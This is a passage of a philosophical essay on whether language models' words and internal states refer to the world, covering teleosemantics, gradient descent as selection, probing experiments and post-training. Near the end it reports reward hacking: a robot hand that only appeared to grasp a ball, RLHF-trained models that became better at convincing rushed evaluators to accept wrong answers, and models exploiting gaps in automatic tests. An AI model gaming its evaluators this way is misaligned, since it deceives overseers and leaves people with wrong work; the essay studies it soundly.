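There is some evidence that models learn such structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick made small grids out of text characters and gave language models a few examples of how words such as "left" and "right" matched positions in them. The largest model, GPT-3, could then use related words correctly in grids it had not seen, even when the experimenters had rotated them. It did similarly well at matching color names to the numbers computers use for them. The model had apparently learned the relations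 among directions and among colors from text.

The same experiment also shows the weakness of relying on structure alone. One pattern of relations among direction words fitted both the original grids and the rotated ones, so the examples had to determine which way was left. This is a small case of Newman's problem, in which forks and spoons matched the states for French cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a matching structure can help give states their content, but only together with causes and history. They make a possible exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other words.

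Søgaard is more optimistic. He distinguishes strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to another representation of the world, such as the states of a model trained on images. He thinks the evidence supports at least weak reference in language models. He also argues that the structure of their states contributes to performance, because several studies found that models perform better when their states more closely match those for other languages or for databases of facts. That would answer the objection that the match is accidental. But the states of an image model also need a connection to the world, so weak reference leaves the same question open for the image model.

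Chalmers's view of vats offers a different way to choose among the matching structures, because it requires the right one to also produce the thinker's experiences. For Putnam's brains, that structure is in the computer. For a language model, the better candidate is the actual forest, which has the right organization and helped to produce the sentences about trees in the training text. The text itself can hardly be the right structure, because it doesn't simulate a forest in detail. Nothing in it corresponds to most individual trees or keeps growing when nobody writes about it. So the reasoning that makes a vat-dweller's word "tree" refer to something in a computer seems to make a model's word refer to ordinary trees, by way of the people who wrote about them.

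### Søgaard's list of positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by whether language models have inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| Position on Søgaard's list | Do the words refer? | Closest of the four answers |
|---|---|---|
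| 1. Models have syntax but no semantics | No | Nothing |
| 2. They have only inferential semantics | No | Nothing, though the words still have a kind of meaning |
| 3. They also refer, through matching structure | Yes | Elements of a structure |
| 4. They also refer, through chains of communication | Yes | Ordinary things, by way of writers |
| 5. Only chatbots that have learned from human feedback refer | Some do | Ordinary things, by way of feedback |
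| 6. Structure and chains both contribute (Søgaard's own view) | Yes | Structure for some words, writers for others |

Bender and Koller hold the first position on this list. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion fits there too, although their argument for it concerns intentions. Piantadosi and Hill hold the second. Because models are so good at drawing inferences from one sentence to another, Søgaard suspects that defenders of the first position really hold the second. This seems wrong about Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that even a model's "and" has no meaning. The view that a model's words refer to tokens doesn't fit anywhere on the list, because on that view the words refer to something, but not to the world outside the text.

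Søgaard assigns Coelho Mollo and Millière to the fifth position, which makes their view seem slightly stricter than it is. They rely mainly on human feedback, because raters reward answers for being true and not just likely. But in their 2023 paper they also allow that a few examples in a prompt can sometimes have the same effect, and in their blog post they tentatively add that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains, such as the moves of a board game.

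Søgaard thinks structure is the more natural way to fix the reference of color words, and chains of communication are the more natural way for names. If he is right, Putnam's brains may be only partly cut off from what we talk about. They could perhaps share our concept of red, because their color experiences have the same structure as ours. But their word "Churchill" would still not refer to Churchill, whereas a text-only model's could, because people who had met him wrote some of the text from which the model's use of the name derives.

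## Is gradient descent the right kind of history?

A chain of writers may explain why a model's printed word "Churchill" refers to Churchill, but it doesn't show that any state inside the model is about him. In teleosemantics, an inner state has content only if it has a function, and functions usually come from past selection. Language models have no evolutionary past, so if their inner states have functions, training is the most likely source.

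Whether training gives a model's states any functions is separate from what those functions are, and even skeptics often allow that it gives some. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that teleosemantics loses its force when selection has favored suitable language instead of feeding or fleeing. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current models have serious trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history, yet concludes that after pre-training their states represent statistics about words. Both objections are mainly about what training selects for.

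Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) shows why training seems relevant. In their story, a bank's neural network, SmartCredit, gives a customer named Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't learn this from the network's weights. The bank explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those of human assessors. With other data, the same starting network might have ended up estimating people's political affiliation.

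But almost everything has a past that explains why it is the way it is. An item has a selected-effect function only if it is there because of something that it, or earlier items of its kind, did. Whether a weight meets this condition depends on how training changes it.

### One step of training

This invented example uses a model far smaller than any real one. The training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the model can choose only between "Paris" and "Rome" as the next token after "is".

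1. The earlier layers turn the words so far into a single activation, which here is 2.
2. Each candidate token has a weight, 0 for "Paris" and 0.55 for "Rome". Multiplying each weight by the activation gives scores of 0 and 1.1.
3. The program turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since *e*⁰ is 1 and *e*¹·¹ is about 3, "Paris" gets a probability of about 0.25 and "Rome" about 0.75.
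4. The next token in the text is "Paris". The loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. It would be 0 if the model had given "Paris" a probability of 1.
5. For each weight, the program calculates how steeply the loss would rise if the weight went up. This slope is (probability − target) × activation, where the target is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for the other. For "Paris" it is (0.25 − 1) × 2 = −1.5, and for "Rome" it is (0.75 − 0) × 2 = 1.5.
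6. The program moves each weight against its slope, multiplied by a small number, here 0.1. The weight for "Paris" rises to 0.15 and the weight for "Rome" falls to 0.40.

With the new weights, the scores are 0.30 and 0.80. The probability of "Paris" is now about 0.38 and the loss about 0.97.

If the activation had been 0, neither weight would have changed, because neither would have affected the prediction. If the model had already given "Paris" a probability of 0.99, each weight would have moved by only 0.002. So training changes a weight to the extent that it contributed to an error, and barely changes it when it contributed to a success. A weight in the finished model has its value partly because of what it did on earlier passages, which sounds a lot like a selected effect.

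However, the program calculated which change would help and made that change. It didn't run one model with a higher weight and another with a lower one and keep the better of the two.

### Compared with natural selection

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Organisms that really differ from one another | One set of weights at a time, with nearby settings only calculated |
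| Population | Many organisms that affect one another's chances | One model, though its parts may compete |
| Copying | Offspring inherit traits from parents | None during training, since each step overwrites the old weights |
| Direction | Mutations occur whether or not they would help | Each change goes the way that should lower the loss |

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein regard the last row as the crucial difference, but they still think training is a form of artificial selection that can give states functions. Weights that reduce errors tend to last, as helpful traits do in evolution. They argue that both processes have a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it, so it doesn't matter that the changes in training aren't random.

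The psychologist Donald Campbell's requirements for the evolution of new adaptive forms support them on this point. Psych Web lists three: variation, consistent criteria that favor some variants, and a way to preserve the favored ones. Campbell said the variation could be blind or random, but he insisted only that there be some. He also applied the list to learning.

Breeding is also a useful comparison, and *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes it in place of natural selection. Breeders have a goal, but they usually have to wait for helpful mutations. Suppose a breeder could calculate which mutation would give sheep thicker wool and make it directly. If the thick wool then spread over many generations because it kept the sheep warm, its function would be to keep them warm, even though the mutation was deliberate, because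 a trait's function depends on why it lasted rather than how it arose.

This supports Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusion, but their reason for it seems incomplete. A marble rolling in a bowl also moves towards a lowest point, and gradient descent is often compared to a ball rolling downhill. The marble's position has no function, so moving steadily in one direction can't be enough to give something a function, and training must have something else that the marble lacks.

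van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro would say that it has evolution. They describe training as a greatly accelerated form of evolution, and think it misleading to call it learning. The choice of label would be important if only evolution could give states functions. But several theories accept learning as well, and they have had to explain why a brain that learns is different from a marble or a rock.

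### Keeping without copying

Millikan's main kind of function belongs to things that are copies of earlier things. This is a problem for gradient descent and for much of what happens in brains, since neurons don't reproduce. Justine Kingsbury gives the example of someone who considers two hypotheses, accepts one and discards the other. She calls this sorting rather than selection, because the accepted hypothesis lasted without reproducing.

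Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, reply that lasting can be enough to give something a function. They imagine a rat in a new place where the red things are edible and the blue things aren't. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and each has a synapse (a connection) onto a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Eating red things gets the rat food, and its brain keeps the first synapse. Trying blue things gets it nothing, and the second synapse disappears. They say the surviving synapse now has the function of causing the rat to eat, although neither synapse has copied itself. On a consumer-based theory, its activity means that something edible is there, and on Neander's theory it means that something red is there.

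The view that selection within one lifetime can create functions was meant to explain how people can think about microwave ovens and traffic lights, which our distant ancestors never saw. If such selection can create functions, it can also create new contents. The same reasoning would allow a language model to acquire functions in its only training run.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, had already stated the general view that a trait's function is the effect that led it to be kept or reproduced more than other traits in a population. Critics objected that this would give functions to rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away, so hardness explains why the hard ones are still there, but a rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned. Requiring that a trait be reproduced, not just kept, doesn't avoid the problem. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates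 any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they multiply, yet it seems wrong to say that their smoothness has a function.

Garson first replied that rocks on a beach don't affect each other's rate of erosion. His critics then imagined rocks smashing together in a rockfall. So Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, adds that members of a population must affect one another through their use of shared resources. Animals at a water hole do this when one drinks water that another needs or helps another reach the edge. Colliding rocks don't share anything they need.

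The parts of a network might meet this stricter condition. Suppose two groups of weights, A and B, both start out slightly favoring "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The remaining error on that sentence strengthens them both. As A improves, the model gives "Paris" a higher probability, which leaves less error to strengthen B. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.99, the push on B falls to about one seventy-fifth of its earlier size. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a group that nothing strengthens will fade. A then lasts while B fades, because A did more to predict "Paris" and both depended on the same limited supply of error.

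One could object that error isn't a resource the way water is. The argument is also weaker for training without the shrinking, because B would stay as it was. Still, this is much closer to the rat's two synapses than to a marble in a bowl. Training also meets another condition that Garson and Papineau consider, that selection should be able to build on its earlier results. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, whereas the sea doesn't build on earlier results when it sorts rocks.

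Garson and Papineau don't count all learning as selection. If a dog often hears a bell before it gets food, connections form between neurons that fire together, regardless of what effects those connections have. In the training step above, the activation also affected how far the weights moved, but so did the error. With no error, the weight of even a very active connection would have stayed the same. In this respect, gradient descent is more like the rat's learning from food than the dog's learning from the bell.

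Training changes a model's weights, but Goldstein and Levinstein look for content in its activations, which the model computes anew for each text. This need not be a problem, because evolution likewise shaped the frog's visual system, not the particular signal it produces when a fly passes today. If weights have the function of producing certain activations, an activation can have a function the first time it occurs.

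### Functions from feedback and from designers

Shea's theory is easier for a trained model to satisfy because it explicitly accepts learning from feedback. In pre-training, a model predicts text, a program compares the prediction with the actual text, and the result changes the model's future predictions. A separate program makes these changes, while a rat's own brain changes its synapses. But Shea asks whether an outcome led a system to learn a behavior, and it is hard to see why the learning machinery must be inside the system.

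According to a review of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea also accepts that a designer's intentions can supply a standard of success without any learning or selection. Engineers want a language model to predict text, and later to help its users. But they write the training program and don't choose the individual weights, and they usually don't know what a given weight does. Their intentions therefore give the whole model a function more clearly than they give one to any state inside it. Umeå University announced a talk that mainly applies teleosemantics to Word2Vec, an early program that turned words into lists of numbers, but also touches on debates about how far intentions determine what artifacts are for.

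Garson points out that it would be circular to explain all content by functions that depend on intentions, because intentions already have content. There is no circle if evolution or learning first explains the engineers' thoughts, and those thoughts then help to explain the model's states. Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes such a chain, in which gradient descent optimized the model, people optimized gradient descent, and evolution optimized people. But Demski sees no need to require the chain.

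Millikan can use a similar chain. The chameleon's new shade of brown gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, and a weight could get its function from a training program that exists to produce good predictions. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends such derived functions against Garson's broader theory. If weights can have them, it matters less whether gradient descent is itself a form of selection.

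Garson and Papineau admit that the two approaches nearly always agree about animals, because evolution also shaped how animals learn. They suggest addiction as a possible exception. Drugs such as cocaine release dopamine in the brain directly, which strengthens whatever behavior led to taking the drug. The brain did not evolve to produce such behavior, yet Garson and Papineau find it natural to say that the behavior has the function of getting the drug. Others might say that it has no function and that the brain's learning system has gone wrong.

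A similar test case for language models would be a training program that starts by accident on an unattended server, with no purpose behind it. The resulting weights could have functions on Garson's and Shea's theories, but not on a theory that relies on designers.

Wu (2026) argues more generally, in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, that teleosemantics and its main rivals explain how a system first comes to represent things only by assuming that it is already organized to use representations. But a network doesn't need contentful states before training can give it functions. A heart has a function without representing anything, and the weights in the example changed because of a number that measured error. Wu's objection seems more relevant to the later step from having a function to having content.

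### Meaning from a language's own past

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that pre-training gives a model's inner states functions directed at the world. But people encounter a model through the words it prints, and a language already has meanings before a new speaker starts using it. So he thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for meaning in the inner states, and he applies theories of what it takes to use a word rather than to have a thought.

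One of these theories comes from Gareth Evans, who held that a community keeps a shared body of information for each name. Producers can recognize the person or thing named and add information from their own dealings with it, while consumers only use what others have added. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and on Grindrod's view a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. He takes the model's ability to sort names by type, such as identifying a person, a place and an organization in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", as evidence that it has absorbed the relevant information.

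Evans also required speakers to intend to join a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so something else must determine which of several people called Barbara a sentence is about. Grindrod suggests that later conversation might settle this. This is a real departure from Evans, but it affects which meaning a word has more than whether it has one.

The other theory is Millikan's account of language, on which words survive because using them benefits both speakers and hearers. If statements never gave hearers true beliefs, people would stop listening to them, and eventually stop making them. A word on a page gets its meaning from belonging to a line of copies that has survived in this way, whatever its writer had in mind. Grindrod adds that the word's past usefulness must help to explain why it appears on this occasion. It doesn't when an ant traces the word in the sand,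 but he argues that it does when a language model prints it, because the model has picked up many of the factors that led people to use the word.

Grindrod contrasts this with a bigram model, which looks only at the previous word and prints whatever most often follows it. He thinks the model's analysis of language is too shallow for a word's usefulness to explain why the word appears. But the bigram model's counts also come from text written by people who used words because they were useful. The two models seem to differ in degree, so a defender of this view may have to accept that even a very bad model prints meaningful words, though it may have no knowledge of what they mean.

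### Changing the history

We can compare the views by keeping a model's abilities much the same and changing its past. The table assumes that the arguments above for training succeed. The middle three columns are about whether inner states have functions, and the last is about printed words.

| Case | Millikan, with derived functions | Garson | Shea | Grindrod: do printed words have meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
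| Ordinary trained model | Yes | Yes, if its parts compete | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary file copy | Yes | Yes, as in the original | Yes | Yes |
| Chance-made copy | No | No | No | No, except perhaps words it repeats from users |
| Model trained on text typed by chance | Yes | Yes, if its parts compete | Yes | No |
| Compiled by hand | Yes, from its author's purposes | No | Yes, by design | Only if its symbols belong to a language |
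| Edited | Yes | Yes, but not yet for the edit | Yes | Yes |
| Merged | Yes | Only if developers kept it for its results | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled | Yes | Yes, if its parts compete | Yes | Yes |

If present structure is enough to determine content, these differences in history can't matter by themselves. The trained model, its file copy and its chance-made copy have the same weights, so they must have the same content. Nanay's account of function also treats them alike, if it applies to machines and the same circumstances count for each of them.

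An ordinary file copy is the easiest case of real copying. The computer reads each number from one file and writes it to another, so the copy has its weights because the original had them. This can also be part of a real selection process, since developers often train several versions of a model, keep the one that performs best and copy it to thousands of machines. That process meets Millikan's demand for copies without any appeal to gradient descent, but it selects whole models and does little to establish what any one state inside them is for.

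The chance-made copy from the faulty disk has the same weights as the original, but nothing about the original explains why. Suppose a damaged memory chip now changes the same weight in both files, and both models begin to give Lyon as the capital of France. Oddly, although the two models make the same mistake, only the trained one has a part that has failed to do what training kept it for. No part of the chance-made copy has failed, because none was for anything.

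Swampman can begin to acquire functions by catching hold of a branch, because his brain changes when he succeeds. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the chance-made copy won't learn just by answering questions. But suppose engineers find ten accidental files on the disk, including this copy, try them all, and keep only the copy because its answers are good. They have selected it for what it does and given it a purpose. On Shea's theory, the file as a whole could then have a function. The same may be true on Garson's theory if the files competed for space on the disk.

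The copy's words are a separate matter. If a user asks for the capital of France and the copy replies "The capital of France is Paris", it may have taken "France" from the question. That word would then have a line of descent through the user back to other speakers, but "Paris" would not.

A model trained on text typed by chance, like the one trained on noise in the Twin Earth example, goes through exactly the same training as its normal twin. So if training gives the normal model's states functions, it gives them to this model's states too. But no speakers produced the text, so on Grindrod's view this model's words mean nothing. He thinks the reverse may be true of ordinary models, whose words have meaning even if their inner states have none.

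Some real models also have unusual pasts. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the most common design for language models. One such program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". Tracr uses no training data or gradient descent, so no weight has survived because of its past effects. Yet the program's author knows what each part of the model is for, which nobody knows about most trained models. A theory that accepted only learning and selection as sources of function would have to deny that these parts have functions, despite their clear purposes.

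Edited models can have functions that conflict. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues showed how to change a language model's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Training had kept the original weights because they helped predict text that puts the tower in Paris, so when the edited model says "Rome", it fails by the standard set in training but does what the editors intended. Harriet Fagerberg objected to Garson's theory because it allows conflicts of this kind, as when an antibody evolved to attack foreign particles but selection within the body favored it for attacking healthy tissue. Garson accepts such conflicts and adds that the traditional theory has them too. His reply is reasonable for functions, but it leaves open which standard determines what the edited state means.

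Merging usually means averaging the weights of separately trained models. If a weight is 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.5, a value that training may not have settled on in either model. So the merged weight has not lasted because of its effects, though both source weights have. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues described a method that adds a model to the average only if the new average does at least as well on test examples. With this method, developers keep the merged model because of what it does.

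In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an older one (the teacher). In the training step above, the target for "Paris" might be 0.9, the probability the teacher gave it, instead of 1. The slope would then be (0.25 − 0.9) × 2 = −1.3, and the rest of the step would work the same way. The student therefore has a full training history of its own, even if its teacher is the chance-made copy. On Garson's and Shea's theories, the student could have states with functions although it learned everything from a teacher whose states had none.

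## 2021 to 2026: does prediction training yield states about text or about the world?

In the training example, the program raised the weight for "Paris" after comparing a prediction with the next token of a passage, without checking any facts about France. If the passage had named Rome as the capital, the program would have raised the weight for "Rome" in the same way. So even if training gives a model's inner states functions, those functions might concern only text, a challenge the philosopher Patrick Butlin raised in 2021. The loss measures only whether the model predicted the right token, so it is unclear how training could keep a state because that state is right about France.

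Whether a model's state is about text or about the world determines what would make it wrong. The state that leads a model to name Paris as the capital of France would be wrong about the world if France had a different capital, and wrong about text if people usually wrote a different name. People usually write what is true, so the two standards usually give the same result.

### If Poland moved its capital

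Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines a case where naming capitals and predicting text require different answers. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly, and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it goes on printing "Warsaw" too. It now fails if its task is to name capitals, but it still succeeds if its task is to continue text as people would.

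Both descriptions of the task fit everything the model did before the move. To choose between them, Williams follows Shea and asks what stabilized the model's dispositions in the past. In pre-training, this was the probability of a word given the words before it. If the most likely continuation of a passage happened to be false, training would have pushed the model towards it just as strongly. Williams therefore concludes that the task of a model with only pre-training is to produce probable text, and that "Warsaw" is still a success.

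This doesn't settle what the states inside the model are about. Suppose a man bets on what temperature tomorrow's newspaper will report for today. He wins by matching the newspaper, misprints included, but his best method is to read a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature. Williams describes a similar possibility for language models. Given a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real capitals and adjust its prediction towards a likely mistake. But it might also go straight from "Poland" to "Warsaw" because of how people use the two words, with no step whose job is to match the real capitals.

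### Why predicting text might require a map

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that pre-training sometimes produces states about the world. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they set two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The writers of the training text supply the causal chain, but the selection condition is harder to meet.

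They argue, in detail in the 2025 preprint, that there are far more ways to describe the world than situations to describe. A model could memorize the descriptions, or it could keep track of the situations and work out what people would write about them. The second method usually needs fewer numbers. Suppose the training text mentions the distances between 1,000 cities. There are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs, but a flat map needs only two coordinates for each city, or 2,000 numbers, plus a rule for calculating distances. A model has a limited number of weights, so training should favor the map. The preprint also cites a mathematical result that predicting text as well as possible is equivalent to compressing it as much as possible.

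*Statistical Structure Failure of Pointing* objects that this kind of learning preserves recurring patterns but does not thereby preserve relations that point to particular things. This seems right about compression by itself, since the same 2,000 numbers would compress the writings of Twin Earth equally well. But Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the writers for the link to particular cities, and use compression only to explain why training preserves the map.

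A more serious problem is that the map survives because it helps to predict words. Neander excluded light from the content of the frog's signal because responding to light was only a means of responding to the object. In pre-training, the means and the end seem to be reversed, since tracking cities is a means of predicting text. This supports the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* that pre-trained states represent statistics about words.

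The man with the thermometer shows that something used as a means can have content of its own. However, his thermometer responds to the weather, while everything a text-only model receives has passed through writers. Cojocariu emphasizes this difference. A frog's fly detector switches off when the fly leaves its view, but no fire ever controlled a language model's state for "fire" in this way. Fires are among the remote causes of that state, but Cojocariu denies that remote causes are enough to make the state about fire.

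Cojocariu illustrates the point with settlers on Mars who have brought a model trained on Earth. Their words soon take on new associations. "Outside" comes to suggest a deadly near-vacuum, and "storm" suggests dust instead of rain. The model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. He concludes that its states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

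But a settler who had slept through the whole journey might give the same bad advice on waking, and his thoughts would be outdated thoughts about air, not thoughts about text. This fits history-based theories, which let a state keep its content after the surroundings change. Unlike the settler, the model has only had contact with the world through writing. People can think about ancient Rome, which they know mainly through writing and other remains, but they learned what cities and soldiers are in other ways. So Cojocariu's case is strongest against a model whose states would all have to get their content from text.

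### When a matching structure does some work

Experimenters have looked for maps of this kind inside models, usually by seeking a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among other things. Such correspondences are easy to find because of Newman's problem, so Williams adds a two-part requirement that the model exploit the correspondence.

The relations among the states must affect what the system does. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in color. The pattern of colors might happen to match something in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the colors, so they represent nothing. The system's success must also depend on how well those relations match the world. Rats have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and the cells for neighboring places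 tend to excite one another. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short path. If the connections matched the places poorly, the rat would take a worse path.

There is good evidence that relations among a language model's states can affect its output. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how models complete a question about the capital of Poland after seeing an example about France. In certain layers, the model added a list of numbers to its activation, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the model was processing other countries, it tended to output their capitals, such as Beijing for China and Mogadishu for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so this is at most part of the mechanism.

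The country-to-capital step clearly has an effect, but Merullo's experiment doesn't show whether it works because it matches the real capitals or because it matches how people write about them. Williams raises the same doubt about a 2021 experiment by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who compared three models' states for color words with a standard three-dimensional scheme of colors. Words for similar colors produced somewhat similar states. But the models might have relied on how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy", and that usage might itself match the colors.

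### Boards, cities and streets

The best-known evidence for the pre-training argument comes from the board game Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs by trapping them between their own. In an experiment first released in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves. Its main training set was 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Nobody gave the model the rules or showed it a board, but after training, its top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 times.

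Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a feature off a model's internal activations. The probes classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for a model with random weights. The team also changed the activations as if a disc had a different color, and the model's predictions then largely fitted the altered board. Judged against that board, the model's set of legal moves contained an average of 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler code, in which directions among the activations marked a square as "mine", "yours" or empty.

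Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such models show prediction can select for states that track what generates the data, at least in narrow domains with strict rules. A later LessWrong post complicates this. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reported that the model worked out the board from many local rules, apparently without learning one general procedure for turning over discs. One such rule might update a few squares when a player has just moved at one end of a row and certain other squares are full. This weakens the claim that training favors the most compact account of how the data arose. It matters less for content than it may seem, since the frog's visual system also relies on a crude rule about small dark things.

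The other complication is that the rules of Othello and the list of moves together determine the board, so tracking the board is also a way of tracking a complicated feature of the text. Suppose two people play with real discs, and one of them forgets to turn a disc over. The list of moves stays the same, and so does the model's state. That state is then about the board as the rules require it to be, not the board on the table. Most of Othello-GPT's training games were never played on a physical board. The experiment therefore shows that prediction training can produce states that track more than which moves tend to follow which, but it can't show that these states are about anything outside the game. Poland's capital is different, because no rule determines it from the words of a question.

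Geography is a better test for this reason. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of tens of thousands of places to the Llama 2 models and trained probes to read off latitude and longitude. For the largest model, a linear probe accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world that were not in the probe's training data. They found similar results for the dates of events and works of art. When they left a whole country out of the probe's training, the probe tended to put it in roughly the right direction from the other countries but in the wrong position.

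But word patterns also contain geographic information. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan estimated the relative positions of large American cities from the words that newspapers used around their names. So a model might use these patterns in text without representing where the cities actually are.

In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues went further by changing the activations of two models that had only pre-training, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. If the prompt mentioned Tokyo, for example, they pushed the model's activation towards or away from the one that a probe associated with Tokyo's real coordinates, then asked the model to name the country. Pushing the activation away made the answers much worse, while pushing it closer made them only slightly better, perhaps because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

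Williams has two reservations about this result. Chen and colleagues counted true answers as successes, although a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable ones. They also changed only the match with real geography, not the match with word patterns. If changing the second would have done as much damage, the experiment gives no reason to think the model's states are about the world rather than the text.

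Success at prediction is also compatible with a very bad map. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and many of them found valid routes between points they had not seen paired before. To see what map this implied, Vafa's team used two tests:

- If two routes end at the same corner with the same destination ahead, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
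- If two routes end at different corners, the model should treat some continuation as legal after one of them and not after the other.

The models did badly on these tests. When the team reconstructed a street map from one model's output, it contained streets that do not exist, some running over others at impossible angles. The team also sometimes replaced the model's predicted turn with another legal turn. For a model trained on shortest routes, doing this at about one turn in a hundred cut the share of successful trips from nearly all to about two thirds. A model trained on random routes was affected much less, probably because its training routes covered more of the city.

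In 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported a similar result for a model trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. These models were small and narrowly trained, so the results don't show the limits of today's models. But accurate prediction doesn't prove that a model represents the world accurately, so the argument from compression can't replace examining what a particular model has learned.

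### Does post-training reward truth or belief?

The argument from post-training seems to answer Butlin's challenge more directly, and Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it their most straightforward. Developers use post-training partly to make answers accurate, and accuracy depends on how the world is. Post-training therefore preserves states that help produce true answers because they carry information about the world.

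The 2025 preprint illustrates this with a simplified case in which judges choose the more truthful of two answers, ignoring everything else. Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In its simplest form, the loss for a pair is −ln(*r* / (1 + *r*)), where *r* is the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. At the start, *r* is 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, *r* is 4 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

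Grindrod objected that it would be odd if post-training, a relatively minor procedure, determined whether a model's states have content, when pre-trained models are already so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content. They also accept the unusual consequence that two models with exactly the same weights could differ in content. If pre-training alone happened to give one model the weights that another has after both stages, the first model's states would lack any content that the second's owe to post-training.

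A different difficulty is that the formula contains the judges' preference but nothing about the facts. We can see the effect by returning to the Poland example and varying the capital and the judges' beliefs separately.

| Capital of Poland | What the judges believe | Answer that training favors |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Warsaw | "Warsaw" |
| Kraków | Warsaw | "Warsaw" |
| Kraków | Kraków | "Kraków" |
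| Warsaw | Kraków | "Kraków" |

In fine-tuning, the favored answer always depends on what the raters believe. A frog that swallows a pellet, by contrast, goes unfed whatever anyone believes. Cojocariu therefore says that the model borrows its connection to the world from its raters. They interact with the world, but the model receives only a signal about how good its text was. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's states from word statistics to human beliefs.

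The difference has practical effects. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested language models before and after training on human feedback, giving evaluators only a few minutes for each answer. The training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 points for programming problems.

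So if only selection can give states functions, the judges' beliefs explain the outcome better than truth does, because training also favored wrong answers that the judges accepted. Millikan used the same reasoning to say that a hoverfly's chase is for catching females, since chases that ended with pebbles left no offspring. The wrong answers are like those pebble chases, except that training rewarded them.

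Functions that come from design give a different result. Suppose an engineer calibrates a new thermometer against an old one that, unknown to her, reads a degree too high. The new thermometer's function is still to measure temperature, not to match the old one, so it is wrong when it copies the old one's error. Similarly, if developers hire raters to make a model accurate, the model is wrong when it copies the raters' errors. But accuracy is the developers' purpose for the model as a whole, and it is less clear that each state inside it has that purpose.

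Learning from someone's approval doesn't generally make a person's thoughts be about that approval. A pupil whose teacher marks every answer by her own beliefs still learns about the Battle of Waterloo, and if she has the date wrong, he gets it wrong too. Cojocariu could reply that the pupil already had concepts of battles and dates, which he didn't get from marks. That is a fair reply, and it suggests that the raters' approval alone can't give a model's states their meaning. But if those states already carried information about the world after pre-training, approval might be enough to determine what they are for.

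Some training rewards don't depend on what raters believe. A program can run a model's code and reward the model only if the code works, or it can score a forecast against what later happened. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is stronger for states that survive because of such rewards, although a model can also learn to exploit gaps in an automatic test.

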